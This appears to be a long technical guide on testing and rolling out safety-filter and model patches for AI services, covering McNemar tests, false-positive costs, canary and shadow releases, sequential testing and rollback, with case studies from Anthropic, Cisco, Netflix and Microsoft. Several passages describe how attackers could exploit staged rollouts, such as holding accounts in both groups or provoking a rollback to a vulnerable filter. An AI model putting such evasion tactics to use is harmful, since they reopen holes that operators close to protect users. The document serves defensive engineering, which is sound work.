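In a hypothetical test, an operator runs 2,000 harmless prompts near the blocked topic through the old and new filters. The old filter blocks 100 and the new one blocks 120.

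| | New filter allows | New filter blocks |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Old filter allows** | 1,870 | 30 |
| **Old filter blocks** | 10 | 90 |

With two separate samples of 2,000 prompts, a rise from 5% to 6% could easily be chance (p is about 0.17). But both filters scored the same prompts, and they agreed on 1,960 of them. McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the 40 on which they disagreed. If the patch had made no overall difference, those 40 should split about evenly between newly blocked and newly allowed. With b newly blocked and c newly allowed, the statistic is

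(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 400 / 40 = 10.

If there were no real difference, the statistic would approximately follow a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and would reach 10 or more about 0.16% of the time, a p-value of about 0.0016. The operator can also calculate an exact p-value using coin tosses as the model, since 40 fair tosses give 30 or more heads about 0.11% of the time. This second calculation is one-sided because it tests only for damage.

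A small p-value shows that the damage is probably real, but the operator still has to estimate its size. The net change is 20 prompts in 2,000, or one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 1.6 points. If the topic makes up 2% of the imagined service's 10 million daily requests, the new filter would wrongly block about 2,000 more requests a day, with an interval of roughly 800 to 3,200.

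Someone should then read the 30 newly blocked prompts. If 25 of them are about drug doses, the engineers know to add harmless examples on that topic before they retrain the filter. A large sample of ordinary traffic is practical because people need to read only the requests whose verdict changed.

Small test suites miss many regressions. At the same rates, a suite of 400 prompts would show six newly blocked and two newly allowed. A split at least that lopsided happens by chance about one time in seven, so the operator would probably release the patch.

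Tests of the main model have to allow for noise that a filter's fixed scores don't have. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) describes using the one-sided test at Amazon to check whether compressing a model to run more cheaply had damaged it. The researchers first ran an unchanged Llama 3.1 8B twice on 25,282 questions at temperature zero, and 1.3% of the verdicts changed. Running it on different hardware or software changed up to 2.8%. None of these runs was significantly worse than the original, because about as many answers improved as got worse, so a changed verdict alone doesn't show that a model has got worse.

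With about 20,000 questions, the test did detect a drop of only 0.3 percentage points in a larger model. Kübler and colleagues also compare three ways of combining several test sets into one decision:

- **The pooled test** treats all the questions as one large set. It works best when the damage is spread across every set.
- **The max-drop test** takes the set with the clearest decline and uses simulation to find how often chance would produce a worst result that bad. It works best when only one set has suffered.
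- **Fisher's method** combines the separate p-values and falls between the other two.

For one compressed model, the average fell by only 0.11 points. The pooled test did not detect a significant change (p = 0.21), but the max-drop test did (p = 0.014). The max-drop test is probably more useful for a safety patch, because the damage tends to be concentrated in one subject or language. Kübler and colleagues suggest raising an alarm if any of the three p-values falls below 5%, which can raise the false alarm rate to as much as 15%.

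They also recommend removing questions that never flip. In ten runs of Llama with some randomness added, 5,604 of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro always got the same verdict. Removing them cut the suite to just over half its size, and it still caught 2,116 of the 2,472 flips that one kind of compression caused. The shorter suite saves money while engineers try many candidates, but the final check before a release should still use the full suite. A patch can break something that was previously stable, and the shorter suite would have missed one in seven of these flips.

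### What the extra false positives cost

On the imagined service, 100 of the 10 million daily requests are harmful. Suppose a patch raises the filter's recall from 90% to 99% and its false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.3%.

| Invented figures, per day | Old filter | Patched filter | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests blocked | 90 | 99 | +9 |
| Harmful requests let through | 10 | 1 | −9 |
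| Harmless requests blocked | about 10,000 | about 30,000 | +20,000 |

The patch removes nine tenths of the misses, but it also blocks about 2,200 harmless requests for each additional harmful one it catches. Only about one block in 300 is now correct, compared with one in 112 before.

The patch is worthwhile if one additional miss does more than 2,200 times as much harm as one false positive. If each false positive wastes two minutes of somebody's time, the patch wastes about 670 hours a day, or 74 hours for each harmful request it stops. That would be justified for a request that could help someone make a nerve agent, but not for a request for an insulting poem. Most cases are harder to judge because they depend on whether the attacker could get the same answer from another model, and on whether the blocked user gets nothing or a somewhat weaker answer from a fallback model.

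Anthropic accepted a price of this kind, though it didn't publish the size, with its June 2026 patch for Fable 5.

The operator should also look at settings in between. A slightly higher threshold might catch 97 harmful requests with a false positive rate of 0.15%. Compared with the old filter, that would stop seven more harmful requests and block 5,000 more harmless ones, or about 700 for each extra harmful request stopped. Raising recall to 99% would stop only two more harmful requests and block another 15,000 harmless ones, or 7,500 for each. An operator that compares only the old filter with the strictest new one will not notice how many harmless requests are blocked to stop those last two harmful ones.

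The number of harmless requests the patch blocks for each additional harmful request it stops depends on the number of attacks. While 200 people a day are copying a posted jailbreak, the old filter stops 90 of 300 harmful requests. If the patched filter catches 99% of them, it stops 207 more and blocks fewer than 100 harmless requests for each of those. Once the copying ends, that figure returns to 2,200, so somebody should repeat the calculation then.

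It also matters which users are blocked. Twenty thousand blocks a day, spread evenly, is one request in 500. If they all fell on 100,000 daily requests from nurses and pharmacists, those users would lose one request in five and would probably stop using the service for work.

False positives disrupt agents' work more than chats with people because, as Weidener and colleagues point out, a refusal at any step can end the whole job. If an agent's task involves 50 separate checks and errors are independent, a false positive rate of 0.1% per check interrupts about 5% of harmless tasks, and a rate of 0.3% interrupts about 14%. Real errors cluster, so the true figures would be lower for most tasks and much higher for a few.

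### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for writing software with Claude. In spring 2026 three changes made it worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how each passed the company's tests. The changes were meant to improve speed, cost and style rather than safety, but one was a line in the system prompt, and adding such a line is also one of the quickest ways to patch a safety problem.

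| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Why tests did not stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Tests showed slightly worse results, and Anthropic accepted them in return for speed |
| Old reasoning deleted from idle sessions | March 26 | April 10 | A bug appeared only after an hour's idleness, and two unrelated experiments helped to hide it |
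| Length limits added to the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 | The first set of evaluations did not show the damage |

The first change, which lowered the default effort level from high to medium, was a mistake of judgment. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and Anthropic found in tests that medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. But users disagreed with this tradeoff. Anthropic tried to make the effort setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and after five weeks the company changed it back to high.

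The second change was meant to save money and time when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, but a bug made it keep deleting reasoning on every later turn. The model went on editing files with less and less record of why it had started, and users complained that it was forgetful and repeated itself.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and the staff's own use of the product. An internal experiment with message queuing made it hard to reproduce, and a separate change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It believes the bug also led to complaints about usage limits running out too fast, because the shortened requests no longer matched the text the service had stored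 for reuse. A test that measured usage in resumed sessions might have caught the bug.

The third change is the closest to a safety patch. Claude Opus 4.7 tends to write long answers, so Anthropic added a line to the prompt limiting it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers, unless a task needed more detail. The company found no regressions in several weeks of internal testing and released the line with Opus 4.7 on April 16. During its investigation, it ran a wider range of evaluations while removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line.

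Anthropic doesn't name that evaluation or give its size, and a small evaluation can easily miss a drop like this. Suppose the drop is three percentage points and one task in ten changes its result. On 200 tasks, 13 would get worse and 7 would get better, which gives a McNemar statistic of 1.8 and a p-value of 0.18. On 1,000 tasks, 65 would get worse and 35 would get better, which gives a statistic of 9 and a p-value of about 0.003. A team with the smaller suite could have run the right test and still missed the regression. Users also got a new model and a new prompt on the same day, so they couldn't separate the effects.

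Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked vague and contradictory. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Testing the model through the programming interface wouldn't have revealed the three faults, because they were all in the products built around it. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* notes that supposed declines in a model often turn out to be faults of this kind.

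InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026) describes an audit by one user, Stella Laurenzo, of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had moved from researching the code first to editing it first. An operator could track a similar measure, such as how many files an agent reads before its first edit, and might see a change before the quality of the finished work clearly falls. InfoQ also reports one Reddit user's claim that the length instructions stayed in the prompt after April 20, though Anthropic says it removed them.

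Anthropic has since adopted stricter rules for changes to Claude Code's system prompt:

- Every change goes through a broad suite of evaluations, run separately for each model.
- Engineers continue to remove lines one at a time to measure what each does.
- New tools make changes to the prompt easier to review and audit.
- A change meant for one model applies only to that model.

Any change that might make the model less capable also gets a wider suite of tests, an observation period and a gradual rollout. More staff now have to use the same build as the public. These rules address the second and third faults well, but they would do less about the first, where the tests had found the loss and people misjudged how much users would mind.

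### The update to Fable 5's biology filter

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic released a patch meant to make Fable 5's biology filter block less. The company had launched the model with a broad filter because it thought the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and it didn't want to delay the release by weeks or months to refine the filter.

Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules to describe permitted uses in detail, and it asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. After retraining the filter on data based on these rules, it checked that the filter still generally reacted to harmful and dual-use research. In the company's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 should now answer most questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork. Anthropic kept a safety margin, and questions about virology, toxicology and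 molecular design still go to Opus 5.

Anthropic published no recall figures for the old or new filter, no count of harmful requests that the new one lets through, and no results from retesting it with known jailbreaks. The only published indication of how often it misses harmful requests is the word "generally". The 85% drop in fallbacks doesn't measure misses, because a fallback may be a false positive or a correct block. Suppose the old filter diverted 1,000 requests a day, of which 50 were harmful. After an 85% cut, the new filter would divert 150. Those could include all 50 harmful requests or only ten, and the cut would still be 85%.

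The company had reason to be careful about details, since examples of what gets through would help attackers, but a recall figure from a private test set would help them very little. Sangfor published figures for both kinds of error when it retrained its filter. The update is good evidence that rewriting the rules can spare many harmless users. But without the missing figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the filter getting better at distinguishing harmful from harmless use, and how much came from it simply blocking less.

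## Releasing the patch to a growing share of traffic

A patch that has passed its retest and its regression suite can still fail in service, because no test environment fully matches live traffic. Operators therefore release it in stages. The sequence below would suit a filter patch on a large service, and its conditions are suggestions.

| Stage | What the operator measures | Condition for moving on | Who decides |
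|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on stored traffic | Verdicts that differ between the old and new versions | Reviewers can explain every cluster of newly blocked requests | The filter's owner and a reviewer who did not build the patch |
| Shadow mode | Flag rate on live traffic, delay and computing cost | The flag rate stays within its limit through a full daily cycle | The same two people |
| Canary, about 1% | Blocks, errors, retries and complaints, compared with a control group | Any increase is below a limit set beforehand | Software stops the release, and a named person on call advances it |
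| Larger steps, such as 10% and 50% | The same, broken down by language, topic and customer, plus the load on fallback models | Smaller increases are ruled out too | The person on call |
| Full release | Absolute levels of blocks and errors, and new reports of attacks | The observation period ends without an alarm | The service's owner, who then retires the old version |

The operator should write the limits down before the release starts, because an engineer who has spent a week on a patch can usually find a reason to accept a 20% rise in blocks. It also makes sense to let anyone on call stop a release but only one named person move it to the next stage.

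### Replay and shadow mode

In replay, the operator runs the new version on conversations that have already ended, so no user is put at risk. A filter can be tested by running the regression suite's comparison on stored requests, but a patched model has to write new answers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took de-identified conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removed the last answer and had the candidate model write a replacement. They counted how often each kind of unwanted behaviour appeared. For behaviours whose rate in service changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a baseline built from difficult prompts.

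According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the tests covered four GPT-5 models and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing any live data. Because OpenAI can check a forecast by repeating the measurement after a release, this is better evidence than most pre-release testing. But an operator also needs to know the size of a change, which can't be inferred from a correct forecast of its direction.

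Replay is less reliable for agents, because their behaviour depends on files, connected services and networks that may have changed since the original conversation. It also can't measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000. On an ordinary day the imagined service's filter lets through ten harmful requests in 10 million, or one in a million, so replaying ordinary traffic wouldn't show whether a patch had lowered that rate.

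Some operators store few conversations. OpenAI has examined whether the public WildChat collection could stand in for recent traffic, but results from Cunningham and colleagues suggest that it can overstate refusal rates. They set the thresholds of two filter systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On production traffic, one system refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%, less than half its WildChat rate.

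Shadow mode measures the live false positive rate directly. If a patch raises the imagined filter's rate from 0.1% to 0.3%, the shadow copy flags about 21 requests a minute while the active filter blocks seven, and the operator can see the difference almost at once. Both filters score the same requests, so the operator can also compare their results on each one.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a small example, a monitor that checks an AI agent's output for failures that look plausible. One of its rules treated repeated boilerplate as a sign of fabricated text. On the first day in shadow mode, the rule wrongly flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared, an error that would have recurred daily in active use. The developers fixed it the same day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without flagging anything. It still passed its offline tests after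 the fix, but those contained only six faults and four harmless cases. The 26 days without a flag provide good evidence about false positives but almost none about missed failures.

In shadow mode, a filter that inspects outputs receives only the live system's answers, so it can't show how conversations with a patched model would have continued. Running a second copy of a large model on all traffic also roughly doubles the computing needed, and the copy has to be isolated from external systems. Google warns that artificial traffic sent to a billing system could charge real customers, and an agent running in shadow mode could do similar damage if its tools were live.

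Above all, users don't react to a shadow filter's decisions. In live service, someone whose harmless question is blocked may rephrase it repeatedly, complain or leave. The operator can first observe these reactions during the canary stage.

### Assigning accounts and keeping a control group

The simplest way to run a 1% canary is to send each request to the new version with a probability of 1%. But if the new filter blocks a user's question, a second attempt will almost certainly go to the old version and succeed, which hides the harm. Google describes a similar problem, in which the canary's response changes a client's next request, which then goes to the control group. The problem is worse for agents, because a task of 50 requests has about a 40% chance of sending at least one to the canary. A faulty version could therefore interrupt many more tasks than its share of traffic suggests.

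Operators should therefore assign whole accounts, and for business users whole organisations, to one group and keep them there throughout the release. They should decide by hand when to move very large customers to the patched version, and warn them beforehand, because a customer that sends 200,000 requests a day would have twice the traffic of the imagined service's entire canary.

The control group has to run at the same time as the canary because traffic changes for reasons unrelated to the patch. *RAW* (2026), which proposes a way to measure how refusals affect users, reports that the overall refusal rate in its conversation data tripled during collection. An operator that compared the week before a patch with the week after could have blamed the patch for such a rise. Google's simpler example of a misleading comparison is a Monday against a weekend.

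ACM Queue (2018) describes Google's automated canary analysis, which tests whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control group, not whether the service is healthy in absolute terms. That comparison can miss damage that spreads to both groups. For example, a patch that sends too many requests to a fallback model could slow that model for control users too, making both groups look equally bad. Google therefore recommends also checking absolute limits.

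Its other advice on measurement also applies to filters:

- Use no more than about a dozen measures, chosen for how closely they reflect problems that users notice.
- Start with unmistakable signs such as crashes and failed requests, and add less clear-cut measures once the canary is larger.
- Run one canary at a time, since two overlapping changes can contaminate each other's results.
- Match the measuring window to the canary. A count of errors over the past hour will include errors from before a 30-minute canary began.

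The operator should also check the group sizes. If the canary is meant to hold 1% of accounts but only 0.8% appear in the logs, the new version may be failing to log the requests it blocks. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, recommend testing for such mismatches continuously, because finding one after an experiment has ended can make the whole result worthless.

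### Looking early without raising false alarms

People watching a canary keep checking the data so they can stop a bad release as soon as possible. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if they apply it once, about 19% with ten checks at regular intervals, and about 25% with 20. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes developers at Netflix making the mistake of repeating such tests. It warns that too many false alarms lead people to distrust the canary and waste time looking for faults that don't exist.

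A sequential test keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often people look. The version by Lindon and Malek fits a filter release well because it needs only the number of blocks in each group. Suppose the canary and a control group of equal size have produced a and b blocks, n in total. If the patch makes no difference, each new block is equally likely to come from either group. The test compares this explanation with the alternative that the split could be anything, with every proportion equally likely beforehand. The odds in favour of the alternative are

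2ⁿ / ((n + 1) × C(n, a)),

where C(n, a) is the number of ways to choose a items from n. The operator stops the release when the odds reach 20. If the patch has no effect, the chance that they ever reach 20 is at most 5%.

On the imagined service, a 1% canary receives 100,000 requests a day. The control group has about four wrongly blocked requests an hour at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the canary has about 12 at a rate of 0.3%.

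| Time since the canary began | Blocks in the canary | Blocks in the control group | Odds that the rates differ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 hour | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 hours | 24 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 hours | 36 | 12 | 82 |

With these average counts, the test stops the release during the third hour. An ordinary test that the operator had planned to run once, after two hours, would have given a p-value of about 0.007. Being able to check the results at any time therefore delays the stop by roughly an hour here, which is a small delay.

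Busy periods don't distort the calculation, since they raise the counts in both groups alike. Lindon and Malek compare this with an old experiment in which two guns were fired at a target simultaneously so that wind affected both equally. Repeated requests from one person are a bigger problem because the test assumes that blocks are independent. A single user who resends the same blocked question 30 times could set off the alarm alone. *RAW* found that repeated users are typical in production logs and recommends grouping the data by user. For a canary, the operator can count accounts with at least one block instead of counting blocks.

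Netflix's test also compares whole distributions, because an average can stay the same while a few users suffer much longer delays. The test took 11 seconds to detect a fault that stopped videos from playing, and 65 seconds to detect one that made them start more slowly. The company's earlier method would have needed 30 minutes or more. An AI operator would usually have to wait longer than Netflix for a result, since wrongly blocked requests are much rarer than video plays.

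If nothing goes wrong, the operator needs a rule for when to move to the next stage. In the test that Lindon and colleagues describe, developers choose the largest difference they would tolerate, and the test ends once the data rule out anything larger. Ruling out small increases takes a large canary. The next table assumes one day of data, an equal-sized control group and no actual difference between the versions. It uses ordinary 95% intervals; sequential ones would be somewhat wider.

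| Share of traffic on the new version | Wrongly blocked requests per group | Increase the data can't rule out | Extra blocks a day after full release |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 100 | 32% | 3,200 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 9% | 900 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 4% | 400 |

A canary release to 1% of traffic can reveal a tripling of false positives in an afternoon but could still miss a 25% increase after a full day. Larger steps help detect these smaller increases and include languages and customers that a small sample may leave out.

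Cloud services often use much shorter stages. In an example from AWS's *Use canary traffic shifting*, the canary has 30% of the new version's capacity. The remaining traffic moves after ten minutes, followed by another ten-minute wait. If the canary received 30% of the imagined service's traffic, it would handle about 21,000 requests in ten minutes. That is plenty to detect crashes, but the requests come from only a small part of the day.

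The 1% canary receives only about one harmful request a day, too few to measure recall. It can therefore be used to check for side effects, but only the retest can show whether the patch has closed the attack route. Testers can still send the stored attacks from an account in the canary to confirm that the live version has the same settings as the one they tested.

### Cisco's release system

Swanda and colleagues describe Cisco's filter system, one of the few published designs for releasing safety patches. Each version of the filter contains text-matching rules, trained detection models and the logic that combines their results. Nobody can change any part of a version after its release. Engineers install each new version alongside the old one, and a router sends each customer's requests to the version assigned to that customer. Normally at least one version is active and another runs in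 shadow mode.

This arrangement keeps software releases and model releases from delaying each other. Engineers can install software updates in production at any time, because an update can't alter the filter a customer already uses. The machine-learning team can spend weeks checking a new detection model. Fixed versions also give the same result for the same input, so Cisco can store a model's scores and reuse them.

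Text rules take the fast track, through three environments:

1. In the internal data warehouse, software scans every stored prompt with the new set of rules and produces a report. The team inspects each difference from the previous set.
2. In the staging environment, the complete filter, including the new rules, scans a large collection of prompts again. This is quick and cheap because the models' scores come from storage.
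3. In production, customers receive the rules gradually, after an optional period in shadow mode.

A rule has to match the intended attacks, block few legitimate requests, follow Cisco's formatting standards and stay within limits on processing time and computing power. Every set of rules has its own identifier, and earlier sets remain available in all three environments.

New models and changes to the combining logic take several days to weeks:

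1. Engineers commit the change, which creates a new version of the filter.
2. They install it beside the current version in the test environments.
3. They run it on a selected set of prompts.
4. The threat intelligence team and the owners of the models review the differences between the two versions.
5. Analysts adjust the text rules to correct systematic false positives and other errors.
6. Once the remaining problems are within acceptable limits, the new version enters production in shadow mode.
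7. The team studies what it detects and whether it flags more prompts than before. Where customers don't share their prompts, it uses synthetic or previously collected ones.
8. Customers move to the new version gradually and can return to the old one.

Cisco gates releases on changes in the false positive rate at the chosen threshold, recall, and the flag rate. Measuring the first two requires reliably labelled prompts, and Swanda and colleagues stress that the labels on harmless prompts must be very accurate. If reviewers labelled 0.2% of harmless prompts as attacks, their mistakes would outnumber the errors of a filter with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The flag rate needs no labels, so a team can measure it on all the live traffic it is allowed to see. But it can stay level while a filter blocks more harmless requests and fewer attacks, so Cisco needs the other two gates as well.

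The design looks sound, but Swanda and colleagues give little evidence of how well it performs. They write that business customers' use has validated it, but they publish no limits for the gates, no count of releases or reversals, no false positive rates and no typical time between discovering an attack and protecting a customer from it. An operator can use the same structure but will have to work out its own numbers.

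Customers who stay on an old version of the filter also keep its weaknesses, so during a long migration Cisco may have to write and test an urgent rule for several versions at once.

### Attackers during the ramp

During the gradual rollout, anyone still on the old version can use the attack. Suppose the patch covers 1% of accounts on the first day, 10% on the second and 50% on the third. The imagined service receives 100 harmful requests on an ordinary day, so the old filter handles 99, 90 and 50 of them on those days, or 239 out of 300.

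The cost is much higher while a jailbreak is circulating. Harmful requests rise to 300 a day and the old filter misses 210 of them. If the patched filter catches 99%, the speed of the release makes this difference:

| Release plan | Harmful requests that get through in three days |
|---|---:|
| No patch | 630 |
| 1%, 10% and 50%, one day each | about 504 |
| 1%, 10% and 50%, three hours each, then everyone | about 71 |
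| Everyone at once | 9 |

These figures hold only if attackers stay in their assigned group, but an attacker may have accounts in both. When half of all accounts have the patch, someone with five accounts has a 97% chance of having at least one on the old version. Assigning each request separately would be even easier to exploit, since the attacker could send the same prompt five times from one account. An attacker with accounts in both groups can also send identical prompts to each and learn which wordings the new filter blocks. Assigning all accounts that share a payment method or a verified identity to the same group makes this harder, though it won't stop a determined attacker.

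The easiest remedy is to raise the share of traffic faster. Three hours at 1% was long enough to detect the tripled false positive rate, so a nine-hour rollout can still catch large mistakes. It will miss smaller ones and any that appear only at night, at weekends or in regions where people were asleep. That risk seems acceptable for a filter patch that has already run in shadow mode on all traffic for a day. A retrained main model should be rolled out more slowly because its side effects are harder to predict.

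Another remedy is to give the patch to riskier traffic first. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, a lightweight probe selects about 5.5% of traffic for closer inspection, and an operator could apply a new second-stage filter to that share first. If the filter were faulty, most users would be unaffected. This works only if the probe selects the attack, since a jailbreak it scored very low would never reach the new filter. The operator also loses the random comparison, because any filter would block suspicious requests more often. Running the old filter in shadow mode on the same requests would restore a fair comparison.

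An operator can also run both filters on all traffic and block a request when either one fires. This gives every account the same protection immediately and still blocks any attack that the old filter catches but the new one misses. But it also exposes everyone to the new filter's false positives on the first day, which a canary is meant to avoid. If the old filter wrongly blocks 10,000 requests a day and the new one 30,000, together they wrongly block between 30,000 and 40,000, depending on how much they overlap. Running both is reasonable when shadow mode has shown few false positives, or when a single miss could be catastrophic. It isn't possible for patches to the main model, because a service can give the user only one model's answer.

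Whichever plan the operator chooses, the interim measure should stay in force for each account until the patch reaches it. If that measure is a widened filter, the control group, which is still on the old version, will have more false positives than it had before the attack. The operator then also has to compare the canary's false positive rate with the normal rate from before the attack, because a poor patch may look like an improvement when compared only with the control group.

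### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Between August and early September 2025, three infrastructure faults made Claude's answers worse for some users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and releases to small canary groups did not catch them. None of the faults came from a safety patch, but safety patches run on the same servers and go through much the same checks.

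| Fault | When it began | What users experienced | When Anthropic acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service sent some requests to servers set up for very long texts | August 5 | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | Fix released September 4, complete on all platforms by September 18 |
| Misconfigured servers | August 25 | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | Reversed September 2 |
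| A change to word selection set off a compiler bug | August 25–26 | The most likely next word sometimes disappeared from consideration | Reversed September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 |

The routing fault at first affected only 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, few enough that a canary could easily miss it. For illustration, suppose 1% of answers normally draw a complaint and misrouted answers draw complaints five times as often. In a canary of 100,000 requests, complaints would rise from about 1,000 to 1,032, which is well within normal variation. Anthropic doesn't say how large its canary groups were or what it measured in them.

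The fault also affected users unevenly, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent back there for follow-up questions. Some people got one bad answer after another, while most noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users active during the period had at least one misrouted message. Counting the accounts with several bad answers in a row might have exposed the fault earlier than averaging over all requests.

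On August 29 a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints jumped on the day of the change, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to it. By then the fault was more than three weeks old, and the other two faults had just begun. Each produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and together they looked like random decline. A canary on one type of hardware could not have revealed a fault that occurred only on another.

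Anthropic's evaluations were too noisy to detect the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and completes the task. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and it promised to run quality checks continuously on its production systems. When users complained about Claude Code in spring 2026, Anthropic could immediately confirm that the servers running the model were unaffected, which may mean these measures helped.

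The compiler fault reached users after Anthropic removed an old workaround. Anthropic had added it in December 2024, after finding that its software sometimes dropped the most likely next word when the temperature was zero. In August 2025 engineers rewrote the code to fix what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper bug. That bug was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and even turning on debugging tools could change the result. An operator that deletes a temporary text rule after installing a trained filter takes a similar risk, so the deletion should go through its own retest and canary.

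## Undoing a patch without reopening the hole

An operator can roll back a patch that does more damage than expected. Rolling back a safety patch reopens a hole that at least one outsider already knows how to exploit, whereas rolling back an ordinary update only returns users to a slightly worse version. The operator therefore has to plan for the rollback before releasing a safety patch.

### What a rollback needs

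The old version has to be ready to take traffic. AWS's service keeps the old servers running during the release and shuts them down once the final observation period ends without an alarm. Many faults take longer than that to appear. Anthropic took four days to remove the length limits from Claude Code's prompt and five weeks to reverse the lower effort setting. An operator should therefore store the old version in a form it can restart, and find out beforehand how long a restart takes. Restoring a text rule takes seconds, but loading a large model onto enough machines may take hours.

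The operator also has to restore everything that worked together, including the model, system prompt, filters, thresholds and routing to fallback models. Suppose an old filter ran with a threshold of 0.60 and its replacement, which gives higher scores, runs at 0.80. An engineer who brings back the old filter but leaves the threshold at 0.80 creates an untested combination. In the earlier table of seven invented requests, that combination would miss the nerve agent recipe disguised as a screenplay, which scored 0.71. Cisco avoids this by giving each complete filter release a fixed version. Cloudflare's Snapstone tool bundles a configuration change into a package, releases it gradually and reverts it automatically if it disrupts traffic.

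Engineers have to practise using the rollback switch. Cloudflare's staff work through the company's own security products, so a network-wide outage could lock them out of the tools they need to end it. The company set up backup access to 18 key services and rehearsed with more than 200 people on April 7, 2026. AI companies may have a similar problem if their engineers debug with the same model they need to roll back. In a drill, the operator could roll back a few test accounts and run the stored attack on them. If the attack works again, the switch has restored the old version.

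### Triggers

Software should roll back a patch automatically when a fault is unmistakable and waiting for a person would make it worse. In other cases, a person should decide, especially when the old version is dangerous.

| Sign of trouble | Who acts | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The new filter crashes, fails to load or returns no verdicts | Software | Restore the last working set, with the interim measure switched on, and alert the person on call |
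| Errors or delays stay above the limit for two measuring periods | Software | The same |
| Blocks rise above the limit | Software, then a person | Software stops the release from spreading, and the person decides whether to reverse it |
| The reported attack works again | A person | Contain the attack, then find out whether the patch or the release failed |
| Users or testers complain about tone, judgment or quality | A person | Read the conversations and compare versions |

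A rise in blocked requests should not automatically restore the old filter. An attacker with an account in the canary group could send requests that only the new filter blocks and so trigger a rollback to the vulnerable version. Counting blocked accounts instead of blocked requests makes this harder, but a person should still review what the filter blocked before rolling it back.

Ready-made alarms need checking too. AWS's *Auto-Rollback Configuration and Monitoring* says that automatic rollback works only if the customer has set up alarms. One of its example alarms averages errors across the old and new servers, so a failing old version can cancel the release of its replacement. The alarm also treats missing data as normal, which would be a mistake for a safety filter that has stopped reporting. And it counts a class of errors that includes code 400, which Microsoft's *Content filtering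 overview* gives as the code for a blocked prompt on Azure. On a service that reported blocks this way, the alarm would count correct blocks as faults. AWS also warns that a few kinds of installation can't use these safeguards, and that they switch all traffic at once with no final observation period.

### The old version's known hole

Microsoft has faced the same problem with Windows. Vernon (2021), in *Known Issue Rollback*, describes a system that lets the company disable a single faulty fix on customers' computers. Developers keep the old code beside the new, and a setting that Microsoft can change remotely determines which runs. By 2021 about 80% of the fixes for recent versions of Windows 10 used this system. Microsoft excluded security fixes because the old code is usually easier to exploit, and they are still excluded, according to its current documentation.

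For some security updates, Microsoft also lets administrators block a return to the old files, because an attacker who controls a computer might otherwise reinstall the vulnerable ones. Microsoft's *Guidance for blocking rollback of Virtualization-based Security (VBS) related security updates* (2024) warns that once an administrator applies this lock, nobody can revert the device by uninstalling updates or using a restore point while Secure Boot is on. Even reformatting the disk doesn't remove the lock. It therefore also keeps the owner from going back to the old files if the update turns out to be faulty.

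The operator of a hosted model doesn't have to go that far, because it controls the servers. It can keep the old version in storage but stop customers from selecting it. It can also prepare a safer version to return to, with the old filter and a narrow rule against the reported attack. The operator should test this combination before the release, while it still has time.

### Choosing what to do

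A full rollback is the fastest way to fix a regression completely, but it fully reopens the hole. A partial rollback returns only some topics or customers to the old version. Choosing by customer is usually safer, because an attacker can more easily rephrase a request to fit an exempt topic than get verified as an exempt customer, such as a hospital. Partial rollback works for filters and prompts, but it works for a main model only if the operator can keep both versions running.

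Keeping the patch in place while engineers correct it leaves the hole closed, but users put up with the regression for longer. Anthropic handled Fable 5's overly broad biology filter this way, and the replacement took several weeks. Correcting a text rule or threshold may take only an hour.

The operator can also roll back the patch and temporarily block all requests similar to the attack, or send them to a fallback model. This is useful when the patch has disrupted requests on subjects far from the attack's. The last option is to suspend the model, but a suspension may be hard to end. Fable 5 stayed offline for 19 days, and Anthropic needed the government's agreement to bring it back.

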